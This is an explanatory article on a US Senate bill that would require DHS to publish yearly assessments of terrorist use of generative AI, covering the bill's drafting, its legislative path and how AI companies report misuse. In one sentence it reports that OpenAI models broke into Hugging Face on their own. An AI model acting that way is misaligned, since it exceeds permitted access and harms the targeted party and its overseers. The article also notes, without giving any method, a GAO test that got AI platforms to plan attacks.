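# Rick Scott's Bill for Public Reports on Terrorist Use of AI: The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act

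## What Scott's bill would require

On 11 June 2026 Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, introduced the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (S. 4762). The bill would order the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to publish a yearly assessment of how terrorists use generative AI. Generative AI means AI models, such as chatbots and image generators, that use patterns in their training data to produce new text, images, audio, video or other digital content. The U.S. Senate's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026) lists Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, as an original cosponsor, meaning that she backed the bill from the day Scott filed it. *US SB4762*, from the legislation tracker LegiScan, now lists three sponsors, all Republicans. We Vote Project's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, an automated summary of the bill, identifies the third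 as Marsha Blackburn. Scott's bill is the companion to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), or H.R. 1736, a nearly identical bill by August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas. The House passed Pfluger's bill on 19 November 2025.

Scott announced the bill on 15 June in a press release, the Office of Senator Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026), which includes statements from all three lawmakers. Scott called it naive to think that only well-intentioned Americans use AI. He argued that enemies abroad also know how to use it, and that the country already has the people and resources to counter them. Lummis said that terrorist groups are already using AI to radicalize people and to plot against Americans. She wanted the government to understand that threat "without limiting the innovation"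 that she sees as essential to American prosperity. Pfluger, a former fighter pilot who flew missions in the Middle East, said that terrorist organizations were turning to AI to recruit, train and incite attacks on US soil, and that police and intelligence agencies needed a full picture of the threat.

The release supports these statements by citing a 2025 finding by the House Committee on Homeland Security that terrorist organizations were using generative AI to make convincing propaganda videos, which fabricate events and sway potential recruits. It also says that ISIS and al-Qaeda have held AI "workshops" to train their members. The release gives no dates or numbers for the videos or workshops, so it doesn't show how often these groups use AI or whether it has helped them.

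In a letter that Capitol Releases excerpted, Pfluger warned that the speed and scale of AI-enabled threats would strain the government's ability to detect and deter terrorism, but acknowledged that the nature and scope of the problem "are not well understood". The Senate text uses the same phrase. The sponsors' case rests at least as much on the government's poor understanding of the problem as on any damage they can point to, and requiring reports is a natural way to improve that understanding.

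Scott's website carries an earlier draft of the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* he introduced in the U.S. Senate. The draft is headed first session of the 119th Congress (2025) and leaves the bill number and committee blank. We Vote Project lists the same deadlines, committees, contents and sharing duties for the introduced version, so the draft is a good guide to what the bill would require, although some wording may have changed.

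### Who would write the assessment

The draft gives the duty to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who heads DHS. Congress created the department in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by merging agencies responsible for borders, immigration, airport security, disaster relief and other domestic protection. DHS is roughly like an interior ministry in other countries, except that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which leads terrorism investigations, belongs to the Department of Justice. DHS would therefore be reporting on a subject for which another department holds many of the case files.

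The current secretary is Markwayne Mullin, a former senator. He answered questions on cyber threats and immigration enforcement before a House committee on 18 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Mullin faces lawmakers on cyber threats, immigration enforcement at House hearing* (2026). He still held the post on 2 December, when Marcotte (2026) wrote in *How Markwayne Mullin Screwed Himself* that he had recently lamented leaving the Senate for it. The duty belongs to the office, so it would pass to his successor if he left, and the reports would continue for longer than most secretaries serve.

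The draft does not name the DHS unit that would write the assessments. It would likely be the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which links federal agencies with state and local police. The office runs no spies, and its analysts work from public material, information that people give openly, and what other agencies pass on. The quality of any assessment therefore depends heavily on other agencies' willingness to share.

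The secretary would have to write the assessment "in consultation with" the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the US intelligence agencies. Jay Clayton was sworn in as director on 3 August 2026, after Tulsi Gabbard stepped down in June, and oversees 18 agencies, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *Jay Clayton Sworn in as U.S. Director of National Intelligence* (2026). The 18 include the Central Intelligence Agency and the DHS intelligence office. Consultation is a fairly weak requirement in American law. The secretary would have to seek the director's views, but the draft does not require the director to approve the assessment.

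### What it would contain, and when

DHS would have to give Congress the first assessment within one year of the bill becoming law, and further ones "annually thereafter for 5 years", most naturally read as six in total. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, for example, the first would be due by 20 December 2027 and the last in December 2032. Each would cover the previous calendar year, so an assessment delivered on 20 December 2027 would cover the events of 2026, the earliest of which would be almost two years old.

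Each assessment would mainly analyze incidents in which "a foreign terrorist organization or individual" used generative AI, or tried to, for either of two purposes. The first is spreading violent extremist messages and helping to radicalize and recruit people. The second is improving the ability to develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. DHS would then have to recommend measures against the threats it had found. The draft doesn't specify who should receive these recommendations beyond the committees that get the report, and it doesn't require anyone to act on them.

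The term "foreign terrorist organization" covers only groups that the State Department has designated under section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act, such as ISIS and al-Qaeda. To qualify, a group must be foreign, must engage in terrorism or have the capability and intent to do so, and must threaten US nationals or US national security. A purely American group cannot be designated, however violent it is. Anyone who knowingly gives a designated group money, training or other material support commits a federal crime, and banks must freeze the group's funds.

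In its press release, Senator Rick Scott's office described assessments of "designated terrorist organizations" that use AI to harm Americans and plan potential attacks. The draft also covers individuals, but the two purposes it lists do not include planning an attack with a gun or a vehicle. DHS could still cover such planning, because the list of what each assessment "shall include" is a minimum, and the general order to assess terrorism threats from generative AI is broad enough to allow more, though an agency short of time tends to cover only what is required.

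The draft's definition of generative AI is also broad. It covers models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content, such as images, video, audio and text. That includes a commercial chatbot, a model that someone downloads and runs on a laptop, and a voice-cloning tool. The definition excludes AI that only sorts or recognizes things, such as face recognition or the software that steers a drone towards a target, unless a generative model is part of the system.

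The secretary must make sure that each assessment complies with the law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. This matters for a report about propaganda because the US Constitution protects a great deal of extreme speech, and many of the people who share it have committed no crime. DHS may also draw on reports it has already produced, which would save effort and would also let the department fill part of an assessment with material it had published elsewhere.

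### Who would receive it

DHS would send each assessment to Congress in unclassified form and could add a classified annex for the committees. It would have to post the unclassified part on a public website, except for anything that public records law or its own handling rules protect from release.

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, each of which writes legislation and supervises agencies in its own field. Six would receive the assessment, three from each chamber:

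| Field | Senate | House of Representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland security | Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Committee on Homeland Security |
| Intelligence agencies | Select Committee on Intelligence | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence |
| Commerce, communications and technology | Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Committee on Energy and Commerce |

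The two committees in the third row are unusual recipients for a counterterrorism report. They handle much of the legislation that affects technology companies, so the lawmakers best placed to propose rules for AI developers would get the findings directly. The list omits the Judiciary committees, which supervise the FBI, and the Appropriations committees, which decide how much money DHS receives. Their members could read the public version but would have no right under the bill to the annex.

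Within 30 days of submitting an assessment, the secretary would have to brief the six committees on it. Such briefings are usually private and, unlike public hearings, do not involve sworn testimony. After consulting the secretary, a committee could also bring in the head of another relevant agency. This could help because the FBI director or the intelligence director may know far more about a given case than the DHS official who summarized it.

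### Sharing with state and local police

The other half of the bill covers how information moves within government, and it would operate year-round. It focuses on fusion centers, which are state or city offices where federal, state and local agencies pool information on threats. Governments set them up after the 2001 attacks, when investigators concluded that different agencies had held separate information about the plot and nobody had combined it. State and local authorities run the centers, and DHS supports them with staff and access to its networks. The draft also refers to the National Network of Fusion Centers, through which the centers share their work.

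Under the draft, DHS would have to review what fusion centers gather on terrorist use of generative AI, add it where appropriate to the department's own information, and make sure it reaches the other centers. For example, if detectives in Ohio arrested a man who had used a chatbot to translate ISIS propaganda into English, the local fusion center might write up the case. DHS would review the write-up, store what was useful and pass it on, so that an analyst in Arizona could recognize the same method a month later. The case could also appear in the next yearly assessment.

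The draft would also require the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI, other members of the intelligence community and any other federal body the secretary considers necessary to share with DHS any information they have on terrorist use of generative AI. States and cities would not have to share theirs. DHS would have to review whatever the fusion centers collect, but the centers would not have to collect anything on AI, and a police force that never asks how a suspect used a chatbot would have no such information to send.

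The sharing duties have no end date, because the draft's five-year limit applies only to the assessments. They also have no deadlines or reporting requirements, so Congress would find it much harder to notice that DHS had neglected them than to notice a missing report.

### What the bill leaves alone

The bill does not regulate AI companies. Developers would not have to test their models for terrorist misuse, refuse particular requests, keep records of conversations or tell the government about a suspicious user. DHS would gain no new power to demand conversation records, although often only the user and the chatbot's operator can see what the user asked. This design fits Lummis's wish to leave innovation alone.

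Weeks later, in July 2026, lawmakers from both parties introduced a separate bill that would let DHS order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Scott's bill would instead have DHS study how terrorists use AI, and leave any decision about the technology to later legislation.

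The Scott bill would not create a crime or change whether it is legal to use generative AI to make propaganda or research a weapon. Existing offences, such as material support for a listed group, already cover much of the conduct that worries the sponsors.

The bill appropriates no money. This is common for new reporting duties, since Congress normally provides funds through separate spending laws, and a yearly report costs little compared with the rest of DHS's work. Scott's remark that the country already has the resources and manpower is consistent with this. Still, DHS would have to move analysts from other work to write the assessment or hire new ones with its existing budget.

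## What Congress has done and what remains

A bill becomes US law only if both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president approves it or Congress overrides a veto. The House passed its bill in November 2025, and the bill has since been with the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Scott's bill went to the same committee in June 2026. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

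### How the House bill changed

Pfluger introduced H.R. 1736 on 27 February 2025 with two fellow Republicans, Michael Guest of Mississippi and Gabe Evans of Colorado. The official bill record lists one later sponsor, Pablo José Hernández, a Democrat who represents Puerto Rico. The House sent the bill to its Committee on Homeland Security, which referred it to a subcommittee on counterterrorism and intelligence. The subcommittee held a hearing on online recruitment on 4 March and approved the bill by voice vote on 25 March, according to the bill's history on LegiScan.

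The full committee did not take up the bill until September. By then Pfluger had written a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736* (2025), dated 27 August. An amendment of this kind replaces everything after a bill's opening formula. The committee approved the rewritten bill on 3 September by 21 votes to 0, and the House later passed it without further changes.

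The rewrite changed the bill more than one might expect from the near-unanimous votes. The table compares the text that passed with a draft of the original bill dated two weeks before Pfluger introduced it.

| Provision | Draft, February 2025 | Text passed, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment due | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year after |
| Whose use of AI counts | Designated foreign groups, and "any entity engaged in terrorism" | Designated foreign groups, and individuals |
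| Classified annex | Only to protect intelligence sources and methods | Allowed without a stated limit |
| Check on privacy and civil rights | Three named DHS offices, before release | The secretary, by a method left open |
| Duty on other federal agencies to share information | None | The intelligence director's office, the FBI and others |

Adding individuals is probably the most important of these changes. Under the February wording, DHS could have left out a man who admired ISIS but had no contact with it, and who asked a chatbot to help him make propaganda for it. But the rewrite dropped the phrase about any entity engaged in terrorism, and that phrase would have covered groups the State Department has not designated, including American ones. DHS can now cover such groups only through their members as individuals, or by including more than the bill requires.

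Pfluger changed the bill's long title to match. The old title referred to threats "posed by terrorist organizations utilizing generative artificial intelligence applications", and the new one refers to threats posed by "the use of generative artificial intelligence for terrorism", which covers use by anyone.

Most of the other changes make things easier for DHS. It gets twice as long to write the first assessment, has more freedom to classify material, and no longer has to clear each assessment with its general counsel, its Privacy Office and its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. The new sharing duty also helps DHS, but it burdens other agencies. Under the February draft, DHS would have had to review whatever the fusion centers gathered, but the FBI could legally have withheld its case files.

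The committee did not explain these changes in its report of 12 November. It argued that ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and Hamas use generative AI to automate and amplify propaganda "on a massive scale", and that false videos, images and audio are becoming harder to tell from real ones. It gave no figures or examples. Its case for the bill did not mention CBRN weapons, which appear only in the report's list of what each assessment must contain.

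### The vote on the House floor

The House took up the bill on 19 November 2025 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for measures that leaders expect to pass easily. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Members had just used it to pass a bill ordering DHS to assess terrorist threats from Syria, and they next took up a bill ordering a national strategy for school security. According to time marks in the Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript of debates, the House spent less than ten minutes on H.R. 1736.

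Three members spoke, all in favor. Guest, who managed the debate for the Republicans, told the House that ISIS and al-Qaeda had already used generative AI in sophisticated ways to make propaganda for online recruitment. Dan Goldman, a Democrat from New York, credited AI with medical breakthroughs and faster work but also cited its biased algorithms and deepfake videos. He called the measure "a commonsense bill" that would help DHS get ahead of terrorist threats. He said DHS would analyze attempts to use generative AI to "recruit, radicalize, or plot attacks", which is broader than the two purposes listed in the bill.

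Pfluger also went further than his own bill when he told the House that "we know now, without a doubt" that terrorist organizations have integrated generative AI into their operations, while the bill's opening clause calls the challenges poorly understood. Both can be true, because evidence that a group makes AI videos doesn't show how many people the videos recruit. Pfluger told Adams (2025), in *Legislation to Monitor AI Threats Up for House Vote*, that the bill was critical for countering online radicalization. None of the three speakers mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

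The House then passed the bill by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and the presiding officer judges the result by ear, with no count or list of names. Any member who objected could have asked for a recorded vote, and nobody did, so the result is good evidence that the bill had no determined opponents in the House, but weaker evidence that members were enthusiastic about it. Pfluger closed by saying he hoped the Senate would act "in the very near future". The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to committee.

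### What Scott's version adds

Almost seven months later, Scott filed a U.S. Senate bill that orders the same assessments. A clause-by-clause comparison shows that his draft does little more than rearrange the House text. It puts the definitions at the front and splits long paragraphs into numbered parts. It also replaces loose pronouns, specifying whose ability to develop weapons is meant where the House text says "their ability". The deadlines, the two listed purposes, the six committees and the briefings are the same. Both texts also misspell "Entities" in the heading of the list of agencies that must share information, which reads "Entitles specified" in the House text and "Entitles described" in Scott's.

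Scott's draft may have slightly changed the meaning of one of the clauses it tidied. In the House text, DHS must add what the fusion centers gather to its own information and then send the centers "such information", which could mean all of the combined information, including material from the FBI and the intelligence agencies. In Scott's draft, the requirement covers only the information that the fusion centers gathered. An analyst in Arizona would still hear about the case in Ohio, but DHS would have no clear duty to pass on a related federal finding. DHS already sends the centers federal material, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

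The House bill, H.R. 1736, was already before the Senate, so a companion bill, S. 4762, was not legally necessary. Companion bills serve a mostly political purpose. Senators cannot cosponsor a House bill, so a Senate version lets them formally support the proposal and gives it an advocate in the chamber where it has stalled. It also gives the committee a text in the Senate's own drafting style. It does not shorten the path to enactment, because both chambers must pass the same bill, and a House vote for H.R. 1736 does not count as a vote for S. 4762.

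Unlike the House bill, Scott's has no Democratic sponsor. LegiScan showed no Senate committee vote on either bill as of early September 2026.

### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expected the House bill to cost less than $500,000 over fiscal years 2026 to 2030, with most of that paying for the assessments. In *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), CBO based the figure on the cost of similar activities. It treated the cost of sharing information with fusion centers as insignificant because DHS already receives and distributes such information. CBO did not estimate the cost after 2030, although it noted that the reporting duty would run for six years after enactment.

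The estimate works out to less than $100,000 a year, less than the government typically spends on salary and benefits for one experienced analyst in Washington. CBO therefore seems to have assumed that existing staff would write the report mainly from existing material. DHS would spend far more if it interviewed investigators, examined seized devices or commissioned tests of AI models. The bill would allow that work but provide no money for it.

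CBO also found no mandates, which are duties that a federal law imposes on state and local governments or private companies. Scott's bill creates the same duties for DHS, so its cost should be about the same, though spread over later years.

### The routes left before January

The quickest way to enact the bill is for the Senate to pass H.R. 1736 unchanged, which would send it to the president. The Senate passes most uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which takes minutes, but a single senator can block it. Without consent, Senate leaders would have to find floor time in December for a bill little known outside Congress, and they would probably need 60 votes to end debate.

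The Senate could instead pass Scott's bill, but the House would then have to vote on it, having already approved substantially the same text. Senators who prefer Scott's wording could also amend H.R. 1736 to use it, but the House would have to accept the amendment. Either route requires time in both chambers, which is scarce at the end of a Congress.

Small bills often become law as part of larger ones. For security measures, the larger bill is usually the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers with a minor bill and no floor time try to add it. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800, by 44 votes to 12 in June 2026, according to E&E News' *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans'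 *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate military spending bill, lists the Senate's version as S. 4784. Negotiators from the two chambers must agree on a single text, and they can add provisions that neither chamber debated on its own.

There is no public sign that Scott or Pfluger has had the assessments added to the defense bill. A tracker page for H.R. 1736 or S. 4762 might not show such an addition, because lawmakers can copy the wording into a larger bill without the original bill number. The surest check is to search the final defense text for the phrase "generative artificial intelligence for terrorism".

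Congress could also act through spending legislation. As of 23 November, it still had to settle its spending bills for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October (Beinart, 2026). Lawmakers could put the whole bill into a spending package, or use the explanatory statement that accompanies the package to tell DHS to write an assessment. Agencies usually follow such instructions because the same lawmakers set their budgets, but the instructions lack the force of law and generally cover one year at a time, so they would be a poor substitute for the bill's six annual reports.

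If none of this happens by 3 January 2027, both bills expire, and the House vote does not carry over. Pfluger and Scott, or other lawmakers, would have to introduce new bills and start again in committee.

### What the next Congress might do

They would start again under different leadership. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, takes over the Senate homeland security committee in January, and as chair she will largely decide which bills it considers. Hassan has promised that one of her first hearings will deal with AI risks and ways to improve safety, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. She made the announcement on 18 November, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published an investigation she had requested, in which it got AI platforms to plan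 terrorist attacks.

Hassan's interest could help a new version of the bill or lead her to pursue other legislation instead. A chair who wants evidence about terrorists and AI could use a yearly assessment, and House Democrats have already backed one. But Hassan told reporters that Congress needs to "act now", and if she already considers the danger proven, she may prefer rules for AI companies to another year of study. She could also do both, using the assessment to check whether new safeguards were working.

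No organized opposition to either bill is publicly known, which is unsurprising because the bills cost little, place no duties on companies and leave surveillance powers unchanged. Civil liberties groups could reasonably object to how DHS might treat extreme but lawful speech, or to the removal of the named privacy and civil rights offices from the text. Those objections would more likely lead to amendments than to defeat. The main obstacle so far is that the Senate has had no pressing reason to spend time on the bill.

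## Which incidents count and who would report them

If the bill became law, a DHS analyst would begin with arrest reports, propaganda videos, intelligence from abroad, and tips that started with an AI company. Scott's draft and the House bill both require each assessment to analyze cases in which a foreign terrorist organization or an individual used generative AI, or tried to, for one of the two listed purposes. The case must also bear on terrorism that threatens the United States. An ISIS recruitment video easily meets these conditions, but they are harder to apply when the case involves one person and a chatbot.

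### Who acted

Organizations are fairly easy to identify because the State Department publishes a list of designated groups. That list now extends well beyond groups like ISIS and al-Qaeda to include eight Latin American cartels and gangs added in February 2025, among them the Sinaloa Cartel, Tren de Aragua and MS-13. These groups therefore count as foreign terrorist organizations, but if a cartel made recruitment videos with AI, it is doubtful whether the videos would count as "violent extremist messaging", since cartels mostly offer recruits money instead of a cause. Neither bill defines the phrase, so DHS could decide either way.

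Both bills also contain a drafting mistake. The text under the heading "Foreign terrorist organization" defines the term "terrorist organization" instead. This does no harm for organizations, because every group on the State Department's list is foreign, but it matters more for individuals.

The U.S. Senate draft requires an analysis of incidents involving "a foreign terrorist organization or individual". The word "foreign" could describe only the organization, or the individual as well. The draft defines "terrorist organization" rather than "foreign terrorist organization", so "foreign" is an ordinary adjective that might describe both. If the draft had defined the longer term, "foreign" would be part of it and could not easily apply to "individual".

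Suppose a US citizen in Ohio who has never had contact with ISIS uses a chatbot to write recruitment posts for it. If "foreign" describes only organizations, DHS must analyze the case. If it also describes individuals, DHS may leave him out, and it would have to decide what makes a person foreign. Using citizenship would give odd results, because a Canadian student in Ohio who wrote the same posts would count and the American would not. Allegiance to a foreign group would be a better test, but neither bill mentions it.

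The evidence of what Congress meant is mixed. The House committee's report describes the analysis as covering "foreign terrorist organizations and individuals", which repeats the ambiguity, and elsewhere refers to a threat from "foreign terrorists". But both bills use the Homeland Security Act's definition of terrorism, which has no foreign element. The federal criminal code defines domestic terrorism separately from terrorism that occurs mainly abroad or crosses national borders, but the drafters used neither category.

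The broader reading seems better because Pfluger's rewrite added individuals and changed the title to cover terrorist use of AI by anyone. But DHS would choose the reading, and probably nobody could challenge its choice in court, because a report to Congress doesn't take away anyone's rights. If DHS stated its reading in the first assessment, Congress could object before the second.

### Whether it was terrorism

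The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Terrorism* reproduces the Homeland Security Act's definition. Under that definition, the activity must involve a crime under federal or state law that endangers human life or could destroy critical infrastructure or key resources. It must also appear intended to intimidate or coerce civilians, to influence government policy through intimidation or coercion, or to affect a government's conduct through mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.

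Because the definition uses the word "appears", an analyst can judge intent from a manifesto or a choice of target without waiting for a conviction. A man's attack on his former workplace over a private grudge would still not meet this part of the definition, no matter how many people he killed or how much a chatbot helped him.

Propaganda fits the definition badly, because making a video endangers nobody directly and is often legal in the United States. If the analyst tested each video separately, most would not meet the definition, and the assessment would leave out most of one of the two subjects that Congress listed. It makes more sense to test the wider campaign that a video serves. That works for ISIS, which has a long record of killing, but less well for a lone American who posts AI-made images praising a massacre, because he may have no campaign beyond the posts.

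### How the actor used AI, and why

Failed attempts count. If an al-Qaeda member asked a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and the chatbot refused, DHS would have to analyze the incident, provided it knew of the request. This is sensible because refused requests show what terrorists want from AI and how well the safeguards work. But a refused request may leave no trace outside the company's records and the user's device, so DHS is unlikely to hear of many.

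The recruitment purpose covers spreading violent extremist messages "and" making it easier to radicalize and recruit people to violence. Read strictly, the "and" means an incident must do both, so an AI-written appeal for money from existing supporters might not count. The weapons purpose covers improving the ability to "develop or deploy" CBRN weapons, so advice on dispersing a poison and advice on making one both count.

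Terrorists could also use AI to forge documents, attack computer networks, choose targets or plan a bombing. The bill allows DHS to analyze these uses but doesn't require it to, so an assessment that left out attack planning would comply with the bill but fall short of what Scott's office announced.

The table applies the conditions to some invented cases.

| Case | Must DHS analyze it? |
|---|---|
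| An ISIS media team makes a recruitment video with an AI video generator | Yes |
| An al-Qaeda member asks a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe and gets a refusal | Yes, because attempts count |
| An American with no ties to ISIS writes recruitment posts for it with a chatbot | Yes, unless "foreign" also limits individuals |
| An American neo-Nazi group makes recruitment posters with AI | Not as a group, though its members might count as individuals |
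| A designated cartel advertises for recruits with AI-made videos | Unclear, because the videos may not be extremist messaging |
| Hezbollah writes appeals for money with a chatbot | Probably not, but DHS may include it |
| A man plans a bombing with a chatbot to frighten the public | No, but DHS may include it |
| A gunman with a private grudge asks a chatbot about weapons | No, because this is not terrorism |

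Neither bill defines an "incident" or sets a minimum size. If ISIS supporters post one AI-made image on 500 accounts, DHS could count one incident or 500. It could also count a man's 40 chatbot questions about a toxin over a month as one incident or 40. DHS would need to set a counting rule before it collected anything and keep that rule for all six assessments. Otherwise, a rise from one year to the next might reflect only a change in the rule.

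### When an incident would appear

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the six assessments would cover the years 2026 to 2031. The first would be due on 20 December 2027, so a report of an attempt to use a chatbot on 5 January 2026 could take more than 23 months to reach Congress. For an attempt on 31 December 2026, the delay could be almost 12 months. AI companies replace their leading models several times in two years, so some of the weaknesses an assessment described would probably be gone, and it would not include newer ones.

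A late report could leave a year uncovered. Each assessment must cover the "immediately preceding calendar year", which most naturally means the year before DHS submits it. If DHS submitted the first assessment in January 2028 instead of December 2027, the preceding year would be 2027, and DHS could argue that it no longer had to cover 2026. The next assessment, due in December 2028, would cover 2027 again. Congress could prevent the gap by naming the years in the bill.

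Investigators also often learn about AI use long after it happens. If police seized a laptop in 2029 and found that its owner had asked a chatbot about nerve agents in 2026, the case would belong to a year that DHS had already reported on. Neither bill requires DHS to update earlier assessments. DHS could add a section on newly discovered cases. Otherwise, the totals for every year would probably be too low.

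### What other agencies must send

DHS would see few of these cases itself and would depend on the FBI and the intelligence agencies to report them. Those agencies would have to share more than the assessment must include, because their duty to share information is not limited to the two purposes. For example, the FBI would have to tell DHS about a bomber who used a chatbot to plan an attack, even though DHS could leave that case out of the assessment.

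The duty to share information, however, is tied to DHS's work with the fusion centers and not to the yearly assessment, so an agency that wanted to withhold a file could argue that it owed DHS only what that work required. The argument might never come up, because DHS could use whatever it did receive in the assessment, but mentioning both tasks would have prevented it. Neither bill overrides existing secrecy rules, such as those that protect grand jury evidence, and foreign governments often restrict how US agencies may share intelligence received from them.

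DHS could give the fusion centers more information than it gives the public, since the limits on publication apply only to the version it posts online. It could also tell them about a new method months before the assessment appeared.

The bill does not require AI companies to share information, and the secretary cannot add them to the list of those who must. DHS could ask a company for help, but the company could refuse. A conversation with an AI model would usually reach DHS through the FBI, after a company had alerted the bureau or investigators had obtained the records with a warrant. When someone runs a downloaded model on a personal computer, no company sees the conversation, and investigators may have to find the device.

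### What AI companies publish

Several companies voluntarily publish reports on how people misuse their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) presents case studies, including one about a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose activity revealed a well-funded covert influence operation. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists other cases from the report, including romance scams, a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and criminals who posed as law firms and US officials.

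OpenAI also publishes reports on single cases. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted a fake Israel-based think tank, apparently to small audiences. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a post from 8 October on "false front" operations. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a report mainly about cybercrime and fraud. In November 2025, it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Google has reported on government-backed hackers who used its Gemini models.

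These reports are useful to DHS mainly for their detail on methods. OpenAI found that people who misuse its models usually combine them with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages of their work. So one company may see only part of an operation. The reports are a poor basis for counting terrorist incidents because each company chooses which cases to publish, and the cases above mostly concern states and criminals.

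OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 requests for content and 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025. The company disclosed data in response to 62 of the content requests and one of the emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, content requests nearly doubled to 146 and emergency requests nearly tripled to 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI sorts these requests by legal type, so DHS could not tell from the figures which ones involved terrorism.

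The same page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for January to June 2026. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but no similar law covers terrorist use of a chatbot. The comparison suggests that a legal duty to report would give DHS far more material than voluntary case studies do, although software can match known abuse images automatically, while recognizing terrorist intent usually takes human judgment.

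### When OpenAI alerts the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, explains how a conversation can lead to a report to the police. AI classifiers, lists of blocked terms and other automated tools scan for signs of danger. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the case, send it for a deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time.

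This threshold suits an emergency service better than a yearly assessment. Someone who translates ISIS propaganda with ChatGPT may break OpenAI's rules and lose the account without posing an imminent danger to anyone. The same could be true of someone in the early stages of researching a toxin. Both cases would interest DHS, but under this policy OpenAI might not report either to anyone.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also did not say how many involved terrorism, so the total could include many cases relevant to DHS or hardly any.

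Rijo describes a case that OpenAI cited as evidence that referrals work. The company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission would be a serious problem for an assessment as well as for a court, because an analyst cannot tell what help the chatbot gave without seeing its replies.

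OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with anonymized examples and data on its safeguards. The first will cover July to December 2026, half of the year that DHS would have to analyze if the bill passed this month. OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and that the company may pause the account after repeated cases. A count of these interventions could also be useful if OpenAI released it.

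### The Tumbler Ridge account

A Canadian case shows how much can depend on a company's decision about whether to report. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that in June 2025 it had flagged and closed an account associated with her (Global News, 2026). The company did not alert the police when it closed the account.

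Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, and ministers threatened to legislate if the company did not change its procedures, according to The Logic. OpenAI wrote in a letter to Solomon that under its newer rules it would refer the same account to the police. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement. Van Rootselaar had evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered later, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

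The shooting would almost certainly not count under Scott's bill. It took place in Canada, and a school shooting is terrorism under the Homeland Security Act only if it appears intended to coerce the public or a government. But OpenAI could also ban a terrorist's account and decide that the risk was not imminent, which would leave the FBI with nothing to share with DHS. The case also shows that a company can quickly change its threshold for referrals. A later rise in referrals might reflect the new threshold rather than an increase in dangerous users, so DHS would need to know about such changes to interpret the numbers.

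Getting the conversations afterwards has also been difficult. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province has sued the company in California. In October OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

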